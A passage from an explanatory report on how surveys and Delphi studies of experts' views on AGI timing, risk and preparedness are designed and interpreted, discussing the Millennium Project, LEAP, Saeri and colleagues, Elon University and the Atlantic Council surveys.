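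The answer format may affect estimates more than the description of the disaster does. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2023) gave some respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". These respondents' estimates were nearly a million times lower than estimates given as percentages.

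AI Impacts doubts that the 5% median in its own surveys is an illusion of this kind. People who think the risk is tiny but want to write a whole number would presumably put 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to read as attempts to express a minuscule chance. And researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who hadn't. These are good reasons to think that respondents who wrote 5% didn't mean one in a million, but they don't show which format gives more accurate answers. As far as AI Impacts knows, the effect has been observed only once. An organiser could learn more by asking half the respondents for percentages and the other half for odds.

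Changing the description had much less effect in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The organisers randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One asked about AI advances in general, one about humans' inability to control AI, and one about the next 100 years. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. But the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording, so a report could accurately call them either a minority or a majority.

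### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Organisers can also describe several futures and ask which is closest to what will happen. This suits futurists, who already work with scenarios. LEAP did this in 2025, and the argument that followed is relevant to anyone considering the format.

LEAP's respondents are careful by the standards of online surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts in the first three waves spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write literature reviews like a capable PhD student and handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any software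 engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

A critic on an online forum objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. Respondents had no option for slower progress, and they might have taken the label "slow" to mean that anything less was unrealistic. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked only which scenario would be the *best match*. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 could therefore choose "slow", and the instructions said that progress might be faster in some areas than in others. The author added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

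The reply explains how a sceptic should answer, but nobody can tell how much of the experts' average 28% for "slow" was for progress slower than the description. A fourth option, "less progress than in any of these", would have solved the problem. Whether "slow" was too ambitious depends on the part of the scenario. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks on one benchmark by 2030. The median superforecaster's date for the same 50% chance was 2028. The software part was therefore not far-fetched, though these forecasts are no evidence about the dishwashers.

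The critic also objected to how the institute interpreted the percentages. LEAP had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Suppose two panellists both answer 23%. One is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The other sees a 25% chance of a dramatic breakthrough, after which 80% of the panel would choose "rapid", and a 75% chance of no breakthrough, in which case 4% would. The expected share is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%. The first panellist sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" and the second sees a 25% chance, so we can't work out that probability from their answers.

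The critic was right about this, and the institute changed its report. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute used the odd format because no instrument measures the "general level of AI progress", whereas the institute can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward people who predicted them well. Futurists' organisations that don't plan to score anyone can just ask for the probability that each scenario will be the closest match, and tell respondents that the probabilities must add up to 100%.

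### Asking about preparedness

Organisers often word questions about preparedness so that nobody can check the answers, even though these questions are about the present, unlike those about timing and risk, whose answers can't be checked yet. For example, the World Economic Forum and OECD reported how many foresight experts *felt* they had the skills to use AI. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that almost all of its foreign policy experts thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI. This shows what experts think, but a finance minister couldn't learn from it what their own ministry lacks.

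Wood's survey included a question on whether governance should be incremental or anticipatory. The question was about which approach would be best, not what organisations were doing, so a respondent could answer "anticipatory is essential" while working for an organisation that had done nothing.

The usual question is something like "How well prepared is your organisation for AGI?", with a scale from 1 to 5. The answer depends on which parts of the organisation the respondent knows. A futurist may know about the foresight team's workshops but not about the security department's plans. The answer also depends on when the respondent expects AGI. If two companies have each just set up a working group, an employee at one who expects AGI in 2060 may call that good preparation, while an employee at the other who expects it in 2028 may call it hopeless. The survey would then record a difference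 in preparedness between two companies that had done the same thing.

Repeating the question a year later doesn't help much, because someone who has learned more about AGI in the meantime may give a lower score even though the organisation has started to prepare. Respondents may also score low to support a request for a bigger foresight budget, or high in case their boss sees the answer.

It is better to ask about things that exist or have happened:

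| Item | Question | Evidence for a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Is one person responsible for planning for much more capable AI? | The person's job title, and a written objective that mentions the duty |
| Budget | Does the organisation have money for this work in the current financial year? | The amount, or a range |
| Tested plan | Has the organisation rehearsed a written plan in the past 12 months? | The date of the exercise, and one thing that changed afterwards |

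Each question needs a "don't know" option, which the organiser should report separately from "no". It would be useful to learn, for example, that half of a company's foresight staff don't know whether anyone there is responsible for AGI. The organiser should also count organisations instead of people, since otherwise a company with ten respondents counts ten times. If two colleagues disagree on a yes-or-no question about their company, someone can look up the answer, which isn't possible when one rates the company 2 and the other rates it 4.

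The questions should avoid the word "AGI" where possible, because an organisation may have planned for it under another name. A hospital could have a plan for when software reads scans better than its radiologists without calling it an AGI plan. The questionnaire can instead describe an event, such as a supplier offering an AI system that does most of one department's desk work at a tenth of the cost, and ask whether the organisation has a plan for it.

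Checkable items measure activity more easily than quality. A company can appoint an owner who has no authority, and a large bureaucracy will probably satisfy more items than a small firm that could change course in a week. Asking what changed after the rehearsal helps a little, because a company that rehearsed only for show will find that question harder to answer.

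## How Delphi studies pass answers back to respondents

In a Delphi study, the organisers show respondents how the rest of the group answered and why, then ask them again. In most surveys, people answer only once. Respondents to Wood's AGI survey could also revise their answers, but revision is the basis of the whole procedure in a Delphi study. The Millennium Project used an online version of the method in its study of how the world should govern AGI.

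### The steps

Suppose a ministry wants to know how many years it will be before AI can do most of its analysts' work. A conventional Delphi study would go like this:

1. The organiser chooses a panel, perhaps thirty people who between them know about AI research, the ministry's work and the labour market.
2. Panellists answer separately, each giving a number of years and a reason. Nobody on the panel knows who gave which answer.
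3. The organiser sends everyone the group's results, usually the median, the interquartile range and a summary of the reasons.
4. Panellists answer again. They can keep their number or change it, and the organiser may ask people far from the median to explain themselves.
5. The organiser sends out the new results and asks again, until the answers satisfy a stopping rule.

According to Steiner (2026), anonymity reduces social pressure and stops dominant people from swaying the rest. If a ministry's chief scientist speaks first in a meeting, junior analysts may agree. In a Delphi study, they can contradict the chief scientist anonymously. Steiner adds that the method combines answers without forcing people to agree, so a panel that stays split hasn't failed.

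It is safer to end a Delphi study when the answers stop changing, even if they are still far apart. *The Delphi method*, from OTexts' forecasting textbook, instead recommends the usual rule of stopping once the answers vary little enough, which typically takes two or three rounds. An organiser who keeps asking until people agree will probably get agreement regardless of what the panel knows.

More rounds also lead to more dropouts, according to OTexts, and dropouts can make opinions appear to converge. If five panellists answer 5, 8, 15, 30 and 60 years and the last one quits, the range shrinks from 55 years to 25 and the median falls from 15 to 11.5, although nobody has changed their mind. Organisers should therefore compare rounds using only the people who answered both.

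### The real-time version

A real-time Delphi replaces rounds with a continuously updated online questionnaire. As the Millennium Project describes it, the group's results change as people respond, and respondents can return as often as they like, see their answers next to the group's, and edit their own until the deadline. Dropping the rounds can save months. Gordon (2007) reported in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study* that one of the first such studies produced information about as rich as the conventional method would have. This doesn't show that the forecasts were equally accurate.

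Everyone in a conventional round sees the same feedback, but in a real-time study the feedback depends on when they log in, as a reader commented under Steiner's article *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*. For example, a respondent who privately expects AGI in 30 years and tends to move halfway towards the group's median would answer 20 if the median were 10 years when she logged in, and 35 if it were 40. The order in which other people replied would change her answer by 15 years.

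Organisers can limit the problem by hiding the group's results until each person has given a first answer. They can also save every version of each answer and ask everyone to look again shortly before the deadline, because people who reply early and never come back won't see most of the arguments.

### Fifty-five leaders and 22 questions

The Millennium Project's AGI study has three phases, and only the second is a Delphi study. For Phase 1, a steering committee wrote 22 questions about how AGI might develop, what values it should have, and how governments could regulate and control it. It then picked 55 AGI experts and thought leaders from the US, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia, who could answer whichever questions they liked.

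In its press release for the final report, The Millennium Project (2026) exaggerates by referring to interviews with all 55. In November 2023, The Millennium Project (2023) told its planning committee that it had interviewed about 25 and "documented another 30". According to The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), some people sent written answers, and staff took the views of others from online statements. Phase 1 therefore partly consists of quotations from people who may never have seen the questions.

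The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for Phase 1. The Millennium Project was still looking for money for the rest of the study in 2023, and it doesn't name a funder for the later phases in its 2026 summary. There is no sign that either funder influenced the answers, though the institute would clearly want to support a study of AGI's dangers.

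Some of the answers directly contradict each other. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought predicting the next token (roughly, the next word) could take AI beyond human intelligence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought developers should abandon generative models as a route to human-level AI. In a Delphi study, the organisers would have shown each man the other's argument and asked him to respond, but Phase 1 just printed the two answers one after the other.

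### Rating the 41 requirements

The Millennium Project ran Phase 2 from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Its staff turned the Phase 1 material into 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models of global governance, and put them to a new, broader group. The project recruited people through its national branches and other contacts, and its *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) invited anyone studying or working on the subject to take part.

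The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes the result as a survey of 335 people from 65 countries. The project's original report, *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), says that 338 people signed in and 229 gave at least one answer, though it also says that 113 gave none, which would leave 225. About a third of the people in the headline figure therefore signed in without answering anything. The list of participants includes Glenn, who led the study, and Ted Gordon, whose 2007 energy study was among the first real-time Delphis. It lists no one as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

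Respondents scored each requirement on a scale that went up to 10, and the project ranked the requirements by the share of people who gave a 9 or a 10. These are the highest and lowest:

| Requirement | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI can't disable the human-controlled off-switch, or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
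| An AGI must not let unauthorised people or machines operate or change it | 73% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| Users keep a log of their AGI use, like a flight recorder | 33% |
| Every AGI contains UN governance software that updates continually | 33% |
| Software inside the AGI connects it to governments for continuous auditing | 29% |
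| An AGI has a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | 29% |
| The UN agency learns from the verification of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

Support for off-switches is probably real, since two similar items elsewhere in the questionnaire scored 66% and 65%. The low scores are harder to interpret. A requirement that everyone rated 8 would score 0% on this measure, so a score of 28% doesn't mean the other 72% opposed the requirement.

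Wording probably mattered too. The lowest-rated item was "NPT, CWC, and BWC verification mechanisms", and some respondents may not have recognised the abbreviations. The BWC, the biological weapons treaty, also has no formal verification system to learn from. Another item, "Recursive self-improvement and self-replication with human supervision", scored 41%. Someone who wanted to ban self-replication altogether might have given it the same low score as someone who didn't think it needed supervision. In the last list, 31% rated an item called "Others" 9 or 10, presumably with different things in mind.

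Some respondents also used their scores to get an issue discussed. One gave a 10 to monitoring for signs of superintelligence, largely because "scoring this highly makes it more likely those discussions will happen". A high score therefore doesn't always mean that the respondent thought a rule would work well.

The project kept the unpopular requirements. Its "executive summary of recommendations" includes recommendations that developers give AGI a compassionate capability and that the UN learn from the weapons treaties, but omits the 29% and 28% figures for them. A reader who saw only the summary would think the panel had backed both.

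### The five governance models

Between 179 and 190 people rated how effective each governance model would be. The shares below come from the project's counts. Respondents in neither column answered "50/50".

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and charities that uses narrow AI systems to carry out the rules | 50% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with existing UN and trade bodies | 46% | 24% |
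| Decentralised emergence of an AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 36% |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

The project's own figures for the top two are 51% and 47% because it added percentages it had already rounded. No model has a convincing majority, and the top three are too close to rank using ratings from fewer than 200 volunteers. The project put the chip centres fourth, but they drew the most opposition. If we subtract the low ratings from the high ones, the chip centres come last by a wide margin.

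Decentralised emergence differs from the others because it is hardly a way of governing AGI. Several commenters said it would happen anyway, so some of its high ratings may be predictions. The question also listed SingularityNET, a network of AI developers, as an example. Its chief executive, Ben Goertzel, was one of the 55 leaders in Phase 1 and later wrote for Phase 3.

### How the definition steered the answers

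The study defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems, with strategies similar to or better than a human's. Most definitions in use don't require an AGI to edit its own code. An office system that did all of an insurer's work but couldn't modify itself would meet a definition based on economically valuable work, but not this one.

A respondent who has just read a definition describing a machine that rewrites itself and acts alone will naturally think about off-switches. The list of requirements also drew attention to them, because it had several items on shutdown and none on unemployment or tax. The high scores for off-switches therefore can't show that the panel thought control mattered more than jobs. The organisers could have measured the definition's effect by giving half of the respondents a different one.

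The questions also assumed that a UN agency would certify national licences for *nonmilitary* AGI, and respondents were asked what it should require. One respondent expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research, and another asked how a civilian agency would control what armies build. A third found the proposals interesting but "based on very strong institutional thinking". People who thought there should be no UN agency could say so in the comments, but they still had to rate each of its proposed requirements.

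The report gives only the final ratings, not how many people came back, how many changed an answer or in which direction they moved. Readers therefore can't tell whether the feedback had any effect, and the results could be much the same as those of an ordinary online survey with a comment box.

### Five scenarios to 2035

The Millennium Project (2024) announced in July that Phase 3 had begun, with first drafts of five scenarios ranging from failed governance to success. Goertzel, Glenn, Mariana Todorova, David Wood and Jose Cordeiro wrote the drafts, and all but Goertzel run the project or one of its national branches. A month earlier, Wood (2024) had published a scenario in *Dateline* in which governance fails and an AI, on New Year's Day 2036, looks back at a world with no future for humans. He called the scenario "self-unfulfilling" because he hoped that reading it would help people avoid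 that outcome.

The finished 169-page report came out in August 2026. The scenario writers used the Phase 2 ratings as material, but the ratings don't show how likely any of the five futures is, because nobody asked the panel that. The scenarios are therefore not a forecast by 335 people.

### A Delphi study with published data

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a more conventional Delphi study of AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed the design, but had no influence on the analysis.

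To qualify, people needed two years of relevant experience or three substantial research contributions. The researchers could track two of their four recruitment channels, through which 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) joined. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Many of them are also named as authors on the article, which may have encouraged them to continue.

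Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

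After the first round, participants saw anonymous comments and histograms of the group's answers. An AI-written summary appeared above the original comments so that participants could check it against them. The form also filled in each person's earlier answers. This saved time in a very long survey, but it made keeping an answer the easiest choice, so an unchanged rating doesn't necessarily mean the expert reconsidered it.

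Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest were dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, and weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures show "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Unlike a weather forecaster's percentages, they have no track record. The 10% threshold was only a reference point, and small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk above or below it. The researchers also warn against inferring that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because the risks overlap and the study didn't estimate their combined probability.

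The definition of a catastrophe is also broad, covering financial losses of over $100 billion as well as events that kill more than a million people. One expert argued that it would be hard to keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. If experts added up such losses over five years, they could count ordinary commercial harm as a catastrophe, in the same category as a pandemic.

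The figures are also averages, which a very worried minority can pull well above what most experts said, and Saeri and colleagues didn't claim a consensus on them. They tested for consensus only on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, which experts rated on a five-point scale. A rating passed if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were on the median itself (50% in the supplement). Of the vulnerability ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% passed, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Experts broadly agreed that users and the public are most exposed and that AI developers and governments are most responsible, but after three rounds they still differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe is.

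### Agreement without new information

A panel's answers can narrow without getting closer to the truth, because people sometimes move towards a group to avoid being the odd one out, or because they assume that the others know something. If each of the five panellists from earlier saw the median of 15 years and moved halfway towards it, the range of their answers would halve, but the median would still be 15 years.

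| | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until AGI | 5, 8, 15, 30, 60 | 10, 11.5, 15, 22.5, 37.5 |
| Median | 15 | 15 |
| Interquartile range | 8 to 30 (22 years) | 11.5 to 22.5 (11 years) |
| Average | 23.6 | 19.3 |

The interquartile range has halved, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If respondents revise their answers in the same way again, it falls to 5.5 years, and after five rounds it is about eight months. The median stays at 15 throughout because nobody crosses it, so its accuracy doesn't change. The average, however, has moved more than four years earlier without any new evidence to justify it.

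The narrower range can also mislead planners. If AGI takes 25 years, that will be inside the first interquartile range but outside the second. A planner who prepared for the range in the final report would then be worse off than one who had seen only the first answers.

Organisers can check whether panellists' answers converge because of conformity. They could ask everyone who changes an answer to name the argument that changed it. They could also ask a random half of the panel to answer again without seeing any feedback. If the spread narrows only among people who saw the median, and few of them can name an argument, the narrowing is mostly due to conformity.

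### When feedback improves accuracy

Psychologists have tested feedback on questions with known answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi groups with simple averages of people who hadn't interacted. The Delphi groups were more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They also beat ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. But many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they differ greatly from surveys that ask experts to guess about AGI.

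In an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only the group's numbers, but when they did, their forecasts tended to become more accurate. Feedback should work this way, with a good argument persuading a few people to change their forecasts a lot, whereas seeing only the median leads everyone to shift slightly towards the middle.

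Feeding back only numbers can do harm. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions over five rounds. Seeing other people's estimates made participants' answers more alike and made them more confident, but it didn't make the group more accurate. In 2017, Joshua Becker and colleagues found that sharing numbers could make a group more accurate if everyone had similar influence. The people who were most wrong tended to revise most, which pulled the group's average towards the truth. When one person had much more influence than the rest, the group tended to follow that person, whether or not they were right.

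Feedback helps when the people who know more keep their answers and the others change theirs. That may well happen when the question is the length of a river, because some people have a good idea of the answer and know that they do. With AGI, it is much less clear who knows more, and confidence may be a poor guide. For example, a futurist who has given the same talk about AGI for ten years may be the least willing to revise their answer.

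Organisers could test their panel by adding a few questions that will resolve within a year, such as the score of the best AI model on a particular benchmark. If the revised answers to these questions are no better than the first ones, there is little reason to trust the revised answers about 2040. Good results wouldn't prove that the panel is also good at long-range questions.

### Collecting reasons

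A Delphi study can be worth running even if its numerical estimates are poor, because it makes people explain their answers to others who disagree. Some organisers make this the whole purpose. Sandford's *The Delphi Technique* describes a "policy Delphi", which tries to produce the strongest opposing views for policymakers to consider instead of seeking consensus. Sarma and colleagues also think structured disagreement matters more than consensus. They argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values.

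An official drafting a rule on off-switches or logs of AGI use would learn more from respondents' comments in the Millennium Project's study than from its percentages (75% and 33%). Off-switches scored very well, but respondents pointed out that suddenly turning off an AGI could be deadly in a hospital and that attackers could use the switch themselves. One suggested making it possible to shut down parts of the system separately. Another thought a log of AGI use would help investigators, as flight recorders do, while someone else thought it would make privacy violations easy.

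Respondents' reasons can also reveal a bad question. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave low ratings to the risk that AI systems themselves might suffer. Their comments showed that many hadn't known how to answer, because the scale measured only harm to people and institutions. The researchers therefore left the ratings out of their main charts. Without the comments, the experts would have seemed to think the issue unimportant.

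They could also separate two kinds of disagreement. Experts disagreed about which groups are vulnerable to a risk, and better evidence could in principle settle that. They also disagreed about whether the companies that supply computing power should be held responsible for harm that others do with it. More data won't settle that question, because the answer depends on how people think blame should work.

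Someone still has to choose which reasons to pass on. The Millennium Project's staff "distilled" the written comments, and the report doesn't show how many people shared each objection, so one person's worry about hospitals looks the same as a worry shared by fifty. Publishing the comments in full, with a count of how many respondents agreed with each, would help.

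## What foresight respondents have said about timing, risk and preparedness

Foresight organisations have run several surveys about AGI but published few of the answers. The fullest figures on timing and risk come from Elon University's canvassing of autumn 2023, although futurists were a small minority of its respondents. *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) lists the questions and the share of respondents who chose each answer. The newest result on timing comes from the Atlantic Council, an American foreign policy think tank that surveys geostrategists and foresight practitioners every year. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers from late 2025. A newer Elon canvassing, described in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), had no question about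 AGI.

The table also includes the World Economic Forum and OECD survey, which was about AI tools, not AGI. The survey by Fast Future and London Futurists and the one by the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies covered AGI, but their public summaries contain no percentages.

| Survey | Respondents | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Future and London Futurists, early 2022 | 199 invited contacts and others | When, where and through whom AGI will emerge; its benefits, risks and governance | No figures in the public summary |
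| Rainie and Anderson, Oct–Nov 2023 | 231 technology experts | How likely is scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI exists? | Likely 45% (19% "very", 26% "somewhat"); unlikely 49% (25% "very", 24% "somewhat"); the other 6% didn't know |
| Same | Same | How likely is it that AGI could one day pose an existential risk? | Likely 48% (16% "very", 32% "somewhat"); unlikely 46% (25% "very", 21% "somewhat"); another 5% didn't know |
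| Same | Same | How do you feel about the advances you expect towards AGI by 2040? | Equally excited and concerned 39%, more concerned 37%, more excited 16%, neither 7% |
| World Economic Forum and OECD, mid-2025 | 167 foresight experts | Do you have the skills to use AI in foresight work? | Yes: private sector 93%, academia 59%, civil society 57%, public sector 53% |
| Aylward and colleagues, Nov–Dec 2025 | 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners | Will the world have AGI by 2036? | Yes 58% |
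| Same | Same | Will AI's effect on global affairs over the next decade be good or bad? | Positive 56%, negative 32% |
| Anderson and Rainie, Dec 2025–Feb 2026 | About 330 to 360 technology experts per question | When will AI play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems? | Within 10 years 82%, in 10 to 20 years 13%, later, little change or not sure 6% |
| Same | Same | How resilient will most people be in adjusting to it? | Very 10%, somewhat 43%, a little 36%, not at all 9%, not sure 1% |
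| Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, undated | Members of its practitioners' network | How prepared is your organisation for AGI, and how much do you know about it? | No figures in the public summary |

People answered the 2022 survey before ChatGPT launched and Elon University's 2023 survey about a year after, so neither shows what the same people would say today.

### When they expect AGI

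In 2023, 45% of the 231 respondents to Elon University's survey thought it likely that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI exists, and 49% thought it unlikely. The difference is about nine people.

Scientific consensus that AGI exists could come years after AGI does. Someone who expected AGI in 2032 but thought scientists would still be arguing about it in 2040 should have answered "unlikely", so the share who expected AGI by 2040 may have been higher than 45%. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's results page adds to the confusion by introducing the figures with a different question, whether AGI can be in "wide use globally by 2040". AGI could exist without being widely used, or be widely used while scientists still disputed what to call it.

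The Atlantic Council's respondents were more confident. Between 14 November and 5 December 2025, 58% of them said they expected AGI by 2036. The survey defined AGI as AI "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". The respondents came from the Council's own network, according to its *Global Foresight 2036* (2026). About half were US citizens, and roughly three-quarters were over 50. The published results don't separate the foresight practitioners from the geostrategists, so 58% isn't a figure for futurists alone.

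Expectations probably moved earlier between the two surveys, given how much AI improved in those two years, but the change from 45% by 2040 to 58% by 2036 is weak evidence of that. The Atlantic Council set an earlier deadline and a definition that seems harder to meet, which should have lowered its figure, but it didn't require scientists to agree, which should have raised it. Its respondents were also different people, recruited for their knowledge of world affairs instead of digital technology.

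Elon's newer canvassing doesn't settle the matter. Almost all respondents (95%) expected AI to play a significantly larger role within 20 years, but someone who thinks AGI is impossible could agree with that. More than half (56%) thought that by then AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. The question treats influence and control alike, so it would count a satnav, which influences a driver's decisions without controlling them. The executive summary wrongly gives the timing chosen by 13% of respondents as 20 to 30 years; the option was 10 to 20 years.

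Fast Future and London Futurists called the results of the 2022 survey "fascinating - and provocative" when they announced a webinar about them. They promised to discuss points of strong agreement, moderate agreement and contention, but didn't identify these points in the announcement. Web searches found no report with the answers. The survey asked futurists when they expected AGI, but without the answers it can't be used as a record of their views in 2022.

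### Reasons for early and late dates

Elon University didn't ask its respondents to explain their answers about AGI, so respondents' reasons come mainly from David Wood's open survey. The Millennium Project advertised that survey in *Survey on key open questions about AGI* (2023), with a deadline of 30 June that year. Wood published comments selected for their quality, so they show how people argued but not how many held each view.

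The respondents who expected AGI soon mostly based this on the trend in AI progress. One saw no sign of diminishing returns from adding computing power and data, and thought AGI could be as little as two years away if the next large language model was good enough. Another gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 99.9% of white-collar tasks within five years, and thought such a system could develop into AGI within three more. Many definitions would already count a system that can automate that many tasks as AGI, so this respondent's date depends heavily on the definition.

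Others expected obstacles. Tim Pendry thought that predictable developments usually happen but take longer than the people most involved expect. Chris Gledhill expected problems with training data as AI wrote more of it, and thought politics and regulation would also slow AI down. A third respondent thought people would build many narrow AI systems long before a general one.

The same disagreement was still going on inside the Atlantic Council more than two years later. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs its technology programmes, told Aylward and colleagues that more data and computing power wouldn't necessarily produce "true artificial thinking". Graham Brookie, the vice president responsible for those programmes, says in the Atlantic Council's report that AGI is "highly likely". Both accept that the models keep improving, but they disagree about whether more of the same improvement will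 be enough. A survey that asks only for a date can't show this disagreement.

### How dangerous they think it is

Elon's respondents were even more evenly divided on risk than on timing. In 2023, 48% thought it likely that AGI could pose an existential risk to humanity at some point, probably after 2040, and 47%, or two or three fewer people, thought it unlikely. (The full report gives 46% for the latter, presumably because it adds rounded figures.) However, the sceptics were more emphatic, as 25% chose "very unlikely" and only 16% chose "very likely".

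Respondents were asked how likely it is that AGI *could* pose a risk, with no deadline, which makes the sceptics' answer more striking. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might answer "very likely" because AGI could pose such a risk, or "very unlikely" if they took the question to be about the disaster itself. We therefore can't infer from the results how probable the respondents thought a catastrophe was.

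The published question doesn't define "existential risk". The term usually means a threat of human extinction or permanent collapse, but Tracey Follows, who runs a British futures consultancy, wrote in the canvassing that the "real existential threat" was confusion about personal identity as people come to rely on AI versions of themselves. A respondent who shared this view could answer "very likely" without expecting AI to cause extinction or collapse.

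Rainie and Anderson found that a large share of essay writers worried more about what people would do with AI than about AI going rogue. They feared manipulation, profiteering and surveillance by autocratic governments. Someone with these worries could be very pessimistic about AI and still answer that existential risk is unlikely.

On the question about feelings toward AGI, 39% of respondents were equally excited and concerned, 37% were more concerned than excited, and 17% were more excited than concerned. The Imagining the Digital Future Center describes the answers to all three AGI questions as a nearly even split, but that isn't true of this one.

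In the Atlantic Council's latest survey, 56% of respondents expected AI's effect on global affairs to be positive on balance, although 63% thought the world would be worse off in 2036. The Council's *Welcome to 2035* reported 58% expecting a positive effect a year earlier, up seven points from the year before that. The share expecting a negative effect rose by three points in the latest survey, to 32%. The share who saw job losses and disruption from technology such as AI as the biggest threat to global prosperity rose faster, from 6% to 14%.

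These figures are compatible with Elon's, because two of the questions are about the most likely outcome and Elon's risk question is about the worst one. A person can think AI will probably do more good than harm over ten years and also see a 10% chance that it eventually ends in disaster.

The Millennium Project's final report on AGI has a subtitle about preventing "the Greatest Threat in Human History". The organisers chose that phrase, and no survey result supports it, because their Delphi panel didn't estimate the risk.

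### Why their estimates of the risk differ

Wood asked respondents to estimate the chance that an incident involving AI would kill at least a billion people within ten years of AGI. Their published comments show several disagreements that a percentage would not.

Respondents disagreed about whether AGI would need a body to be dangerous. One named Simon put the risk at 1%, partly because AGI would need a large-scale physical form to do so much damage. Jenina Bas thought it could use people instead. Bas argued that people already follow automated systems without question, as they do in call centres, and would carry out an AGI's plans if those plans suited their own aims. If Bas is right, Simon's main reason for a low estimate is wrong.

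They also disagreed about whether AGI would compete with humans. Tony Czarnecki thought AGI would almost certainly cause extinction if developers failed to give it human values and then lost control of it, because it would have its own goals and need a continuous supply of energy and resources. Pendry thought intellectuals were prone to apocalyptic thinking and underestimated people's resilience and instinct for self-preservation, but he also thought it would be foolish to say there was no risk. Pendry's view is a reason to be suspicious of high risk estimates in general, but it doesn't identify a flaw in Czarnecki's argument.

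A third dispute was over whether slowing down would help. A respondent named Neil said his estimate would *rise* if governments halted progress or kept AI in the hands of a few people. He argued that developers who release each system after reasonable tests find its faults while the risks are low, whereas after a pause a powerful system might arrive without those lessons. But a participant in Wood's follow-up survey, published by Transpolitica, expected AI's abilities to grow much faster than people's skill at specifying what they want from it. If so, developers would still learn from each release, but they would fall further behind each time.

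Some respondents weren't sure the question had an answer. Brian Hunter could imagine a nuclear strike, a long power cut or an engineered virus, but didn't know how anyone could put a percentage on something "as yet intangible". Wood's options didn't include "don't know", so anyone unsure could only guess or skip the question.

### How to read a near-even split

A result like 45% to 49% could mean that respondents form two confident camps, or that most are unsure and lean slightly one way or the other.

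Elon's four answer options show a little about how sure respondents were. Half of them chose one of the "somewhat" answers on timing and 44% chose one of the "very" answers, so they weren't all close to undecided. But one person might say "very likely" at 70% and another only at 95%. The table below shows two invented sets of probabilities that would both fit the 2023 answers.

| Answer on AGI consensus by 2040 | Share | Probability if views are far apart | Probability if views are close |
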